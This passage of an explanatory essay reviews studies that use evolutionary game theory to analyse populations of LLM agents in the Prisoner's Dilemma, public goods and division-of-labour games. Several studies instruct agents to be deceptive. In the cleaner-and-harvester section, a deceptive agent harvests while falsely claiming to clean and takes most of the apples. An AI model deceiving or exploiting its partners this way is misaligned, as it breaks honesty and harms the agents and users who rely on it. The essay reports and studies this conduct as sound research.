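Das has since helped apply it to language models. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, had pairs of agents running the model Gemma-3-12B play 30 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Mutual cooperation paid 3 each and mutual defection 1 each, while a lone defector got 5 and its partner nothing. A "trembling hand" reversed each choice with a probability of 10 per cent. Private instructions made an agent neutral (it simply maximised its payoff), benevolent (it was not to deceive or exploit) or deceptive.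 Each pairing played 15 games with messages between rounds and 15 without. The published table gives average payoffs per round, which fit the results for agents that could exchange messages:

| | Against neutral | Against deceptive | Against benevolent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Neutral** | 2.33 | 1.55 | 1.84 |
| **Deceptive** | 1.69 | 1.45 | 1.63 |
| **Benevolent** | 2.34 | 1.68 | 1.90 |

A population of one type is a sink if that type earns more against itself than any other type earns against it. Each column therefore settles one case:

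- If everyone is neutral, a deceptive newcomer earns 0.64 less than the residents but a benevolent one earns 0.01 more, so this state is a saddle.
- If everyone is deceptive, both kinds of newcomer earn more, so this state is a source.
- If everyone is benevolent, neutral newcomers earn 0.06 less and deceptive ones 0.27 less, so this state is a sink.

Benevolent agents have the highest payoff in every column, so they take over from any mixed start. Everyone then earns only 1.90, compared with 2.33 in a neutral population, because the benevolent agents chose to cooperate in only about a third of rounds. The takeover would also be very slow, since benevolent agents would need about 300 units of time to grow from 1 to 50 per cent of an otherwise neutral population.

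### How alpha-Rank differs

In 2019, Shayegan Omidshafiei and colleagues at DeepMind proposed another way to analyse such tables. Their method, alpha-Rank, gives each player in the game its own population and assumes that mutants are very rare. A mutant type takes over its population or dies out before the next one arrives, so each population nearly always contains a single type. The system jumps from one combination of types to another, and jumps that raise the mutant's payoff are more likely. Alpha-Rank scores each combination by the share of time the system spends in it over the long run. The parameter *α* sets how strongly payoffs influence the jumps.

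In the two-task game with two populations, a mutant that switches tasks gains when both populations do the same task, but not when they do different tasks. With strong selection, alpha-Rank therefore gives each of the two ways of splitting the tasks a score of about one half, and gives the outcomes where both populations do the same task a score near zero.

The method always produces a single ranking, even for games in which replicator dynamics cycles for ever, but it leaves out mixed populations and basins of attraction. It cannot find the stable share of 60 per cent A in a single population, so replicator dynamics is better for studying role shares.

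### How sampling error carries through

Every measured payoff has a sampling error, and stability depends on differences between payoffs, which may be small. Suppose each of the four measured payoffs in the two-task game had a standard error of 0.2. The stable share of A depends on two payoff gaps, 3 and 2, and its standard error would be about 4 percentage points. If the gaps were only 0.3 and 0.2, the stable share would still be 60 per cent, but the same errors would leave it practically unknown.

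Tirapongprasert and colleagues dealt with this by resampling. For each pairing, they drew new sets of games with replacement from the recorded games. They then calculated a new payoff table and classified its rest points, repeating the whole procedure 2,000 times. Without messages, the neutral population was stable in 86 per cent of the tables and the deceptive one in 26 per cent. These figures add up to 112, so both were stable in at least 12 per cent of the tables, where the starting point would have determined which one the population reached.

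With messages, the benevolent population was stable in 70 per cent of the tables. If the errors are roughly normal, this implies a standard error of about 0.11 for the gap between 1.90 and 1.84. With the same standard error, the 0.01 gap in the neutral column would reverse in almost half of all samples, and the neutral population could then be stable as well. Reducing the standard error to half of that gap would take nearly 8,000 games per pairing instead of 15. The evidence against deceptive agents is much stronger, because their payoffs are at least 0.2 lower than those of benevolent agents in all three comparisons.

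Resampling measures only the chance variation in the games played. A sink is stable against the other types in the payoff table, but a type missing from the table might still invade.

### Agents that write programs

Tirapongprasert and colleagues asked their agents for a move in every round. In other studies, language models write a complete strategy as a computer program. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, let two agents running the model Kimi-K2 read each other's previous program before writing a new one. The agents wrote a program for each of ten matches, and each match was ten rounds of a game. One type of agent only maximised its payoff, another did so without deception or exploitation, and a third used deception where it helped.

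Each entry in the payoff table is an average over ten runs of one pairing. In the Coin Game, where players on a grid can take coins that belong to the other, the pure payoff-maximisers took over from every starting mix. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both the cooperative and the deceptive populations were stable. Because the analysis uses averages, it is unclear whether both would remain stable in another ten runs. The agents also changed their programs between the matches in a run, so a longer series of matches could produce a different table.

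Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) compared Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini, using three styles of prompt for each. With each prompt style, each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for the Prisoner's Dilemma. The strategies played matches of 1,000 rounds. The study simulated evolution with a Moran process, the one-by-one replacement that Nowak and colleagues studied, using a population of 12 and 500 runs per condition.

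When the three attitudes started with four agents each, the cooperative one was the most frequent winner in ten of the twelve combinations. Reversing 10 per cent of moves at random made aggressive outcomes more common in all twelve.

The published payoffs show how much the finite population matters. In nine of the twelve combinations, cooperative agents earned more than aggressive ones against all three attitudes. Replicator dynamics would therefore eliminate aggression in these nine cases from any mixed start. In the Moran process, however, between 12 and 62 per cent of runs ended with aggressive agents only, if 8 of the 12 agents were aggressive at the start. Three of the nine cases are shown here, with average payoffs calculated on the assumption that each agent in the starting population plays all the others:

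| Model and prompt | Aggressive agents earn | Cooperative agents earn | Runs ending all aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, default | 1.32 | 2.19 | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, default | 1.04 | 1.58 | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, self-refined | 2.55 | 2.82 | 59% |

In the last row, the model had criticised and rewritten its own strategies. Cooperative agents still earn 11 per cent more, but among 12 agents this advantage is usually too small to overcome an aggressive majority.

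Running the process 500 times makes these percentages precise for the strategies the models wrote, but it does not show how much the percentages would change if each model wrote another 75 strategies. Zúñiga Bolívar restricts the conclusions to the strategies tested.

Each model in that study also translated its own strategies from words into code, so differences in programming skill could look like differences in attitude. *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) therefore used GPT-5.4 Mini to translate the strategies of four Chinese models. Cooperation was the most frequent winner in six of twelve combinations with this translator, and in nine when DeepSeek V4 did the translating. Many combinations were near-ties between cooperative and neutral agents, so a small change in the code could alter the count. The proportion of aggressive outcomes depended less on the translator. With the default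 prompt it ranged from 1 per cent for Qwen3-Max to 9 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

### Hundreds of users who copy each other

Real services may involve many agents at once. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated 512 users, each with an assistant based on Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini. Each user told their assistant to be either collective or selfish. For each combination of game, model and attitude, the researchers had the model write 512 strategies, or 9,216 in all.

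In every generation, the assistants played in random groups of 4 or 64. Each user then looked at one other user and might copy that user's model and attitude, with a higher probability if the other had earned more. The copying probability followed the Fermi rule, which does not generally lead to the replicator equation. Here, though, payoffs ran from 0 to 1 and selection was weak enough that the net flow between two setups was within 8 per cent of being proportional to the payoff difference. The average changes should therefore resemble replicator dynamics. These are the results at the end of 2,000 generations, averaged over 100 runs:

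| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Welfare is the group's total payoff on a scale from the lowest possible to the highest. In all three games, large groups ended up mostly selfish and had low welfare.

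Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups do better because some consist entirely of collective users and prosper. The payoffs in the public goods game also favour small groups. Contributions double in value and are shared equally, so a contributor gets back half of its contribution in a group of 4, but only 3 per cent in a group of 64. An agent therefore gains more from selfishness in the larger group, even before any strategy responds to the others.

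The collective-risk game resembles a division of labour. Everyone gets 2 if at least half the group contributes, and anyone who does not contribute gets an extra 1. The best outcome is for exactly half to contribute, but the agents cannot communicate, have no labels to determine who should contribute, and see only how many contributed in the previous round. When every strategy in the group was collective, too many agents contributed. Welfare was highest when only about half the strategies were collective, so the split between attitudes partly substituted for assigned roles.

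### An artificial village

In *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked directly for a division of labour. Their simulated village had 18 DeepSeek-V3 agents: two families of six and six agents with no relatives. In each of 30 rounds, the agents formed communities and discussed who should do what, then each decided how to divide its time between producing three goods. Each community pooled its output and shared it out according to its members' preferences. Agents became more skilled at producing a good as they spent more time on it. All agents began with equal skills in one version of the simulation, while in the other each group of six began with greater skill at a different good.

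Ji and colleagues measured specialisation with a "lock-in" index, which reached 0.972 with equal skills and 0.985 with complementary skills. They concluded that a stable division of labour had emerged without central coordination.

The index cannot support this. It is the cosine between two lists of numbers, which equals 1 when the lists have the same proportions, but the paper is inconsistent about which lists it compares. The formula uses an agent's skills and its preferences as a consumer, so a village in which every agent was good at making exactly what it wanted to consume would score 1, although its members would have little need of each other. Elsewhere the paper compares an agent's skills with how it divides its labour. By that definition, an agent with equal skills scores 1 if it spends a third of its time on each good, but only 0.58 at first if it works on a single good.

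Learning by doing then raises the second version of the index for any agent with steady habits. Agents with equal skills start at 2 for every good and gain 1 point per round, divided among the goods in proportion to the time spent on each. After 30 rounds, a full specialist has skills of 32, 2 and 2 and scores 0.996. An agent that always splits its time 50, 30 and 20 per cent has skills of 17, 11 and 8 and scores 0.998. A high value therefore shows that agents kept to their habits, but not that they did different jobs. Ji and colleagues also define a measure of how unequally each agent divides its time, which is much closer to what they wanted to measure.

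When they removed the parts of the program that handled emotion, ethics and social identity, the index rose from 0.971 to 0.979. They took this as evidence that specialisation comes largely from the language models themselves, but the skill formula would give a similar result for any agent that rarely changed its mind. Their comparison with other models is also doubtful, because the figures for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini are identical on nearly every measure. Gemini-2.5-flash-lite scored 0.833 with and without the extra parts.

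Another possible role is coordinator. Agents that made more proposals had more influence over how others worked, and the number of proposals explained most of the differences in influence. Part of this link is true by definition, because the measure sets influence to zero for an agent that makes no proposals to others.

The index stopped changing in the later rounds, so the village had settled, but that does not establish whether it would return to the same state after a disturbance. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that they left out external shocks such as migration and scarcity. Their comparisons between good and bad rounds use variation that arose within the simulation, and changing the agents' skills or modules before a run does not disturb a settled village. A direct test would swap two agents' jobs halfway through a run, or replace some specialists with generalists, and record whether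 the role shares and assignments recovered.

### Cleaners and harvesters

Tirapongprasert and colleagues did run a kind of invasion test, in a game with two clearly different jobs. In each round, four agents chose between harvesting apples and cleaning up waste. Only harvesters got apples, but too much waste destroyed the crop, and on average two agents had to clean in every round to keep up. The researchers placed one agent of a different type among three that were alike. These are the payoffs per round with one deceptive agent among three benevolent ones:

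| | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive agent | 3.76 | 7.13 |
| Each benevolent agent | 2.14 | 1.38 |
| Whole group | 10.18 | 11.27 |

With messages, the deceptive agent often harvested while claiming to clean, and the three benevolent agents cleaned more. They each cleaned 71 to 78 per cent of the time, which supplied slightly more than two cleaners per round on average, so they did nearly all the necessary work. This division of labour was more productive than the one without messages, but the deceptive agent took 63 per cent of the apples. The benevolent agents could not punish it without letting the waste build up for everyone.

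The ESS test compares the deceptive agent's payoff with that of benevolent agents in groups without an invader, because most of the population is in such groups when invaders are rare. The deceptive agent's payoff was almost certainly higher, since none of the mixed groups averaged more than 2.9 per agent. Deceptive agents would therefore be able to invade the same population that resisted them in the two-player game. With messages, a single benevolent agent among three deceptive ones earned 0.79, while the deceptive agents earned 3.32 each, so deceptive agents would probably keep a majority once they had one.

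### What does the selecting?

Language models do not have offspring, and playing a game does not change their weights. Replicator dynamics can describe how a population of them changes only if some other process makes types with higher payoffs more common.

Users could switch to assistants that earn more, as they do in the model by Willis and colleagues. They note that the model omits brand loyalty, switching costs and everything else users care about besides payoffs. Their results depended on how strongly payoffs influenced copying, although larger groups remained at greater risk. Users who choose an assistant for its price or writing style may spread a strategy that does badly in the game.

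People could also copy successful prompts, but a prompt does not fix an agent's strategy. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) told five commercial models to be either cooperative or selfish in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Qwen3 and Grok 4.20 cooperated more when told to be selfish. A prompt copied from one model to another may therefore produce an agent that belongs in a different row of the payoff table.

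Developers apply selection, by their own measure of success, when they retrain or replace a model. The change reaches all of the model's users at about the same time. In the public goods game with groups of 64, 73 per cent of the simulated users ended up with GPT-5.4 Mini, so an update to that model would alter nearly three quarters of the population in one step. An ESS resists only mutants whose share stays below its invasion barrier, so it would offer little protection against such an update.

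An update can also change the payoffs. Zúñiga Bolívar compared the new models' results with those of their predecessors, starting from equal numbers of each attitude and using the default prompt. Aggressive outcomes fell from 14 per cent for ChatGPT-4o to 2 per cent for GPT-5.4 Mini, but hardly changed between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (4 and 2 per cent).

Even without an update, an agent's behaviour can drift as its memory changes. Kozobarich (2026), in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, followed the AI Village, a public experiment in which 27 agents work on shared goals for eight hours a day. After every 40 actions, an agent decides what to add to its memory file, and it condenses the file when it gets too long. Conclusions tend to survive this process, while doubts and reasons disappear. If an agent depends on memory to keep its role,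 the role would have to survive many such summaries.

### The same game in different units

Multiplying every payoff by ten changes the speed of the replicator equation but not its path. Han and colleagues tested whether the behaviour of language models is also unaffected by the scale of payoffs. They stated the payoffs as penalties: 2 each for mutual cooperation, 6 each for mutual defection, and 0 for a lone defector whose partner received 10. They multiplied these numbers by ten factors between 0.01 and 1,000. Each model played against itself for ten rounds at a time, in five languages, for a total of 10,000 games.

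Changing the units changed the cooperation rates of all five models. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate varied by 8 percentage points, and Grok 4.20's by 64, from 27 to 91 per cent. The rates also moved in different directions, so an average across the models describes none of them well. At the two smallest scales, all five cooperated more when told to be selfish.

Payoff table entries measured at one scale therefore can't be rescaled for another. Two Grok agents choosing independently at the rates above would each expect a penalty of 5.3 at the least cooperative scale and 2.5 at the most cooperative one, after conversion to the same units. A population analysis could give different results with these two numbers, although the rules of the game are the same.

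Han and colleagues also compared the models with a simulated population of 100 agents that copied one another's rules. Larger payoffs make these agents more likely to copy whoever earned more, so the rule "always defect" became more common as the payoff scale increased. Across the language models, play resembling this rule became less common, mainly because of GPT-5.4 Nano and Grok. At scales of 0.25 and above, 26 to 31 per cent of the models' play came closest to "always defect", compared with 45 to 100 per cent in the simulated population.

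These results are compatible. The simulation describes which rules spread when agents replace their own with more successful ones. The language models kept the same weights and instructions throughout, so this process could not occur. Their cooperation is therefore not evidence that cooperation would survive selection, and the simulation does not predict how a given model will behave. To connect the two, researchers would have to observe actual users or developers replacing agents, measure what they select for, and measure the payoffs again after each change.
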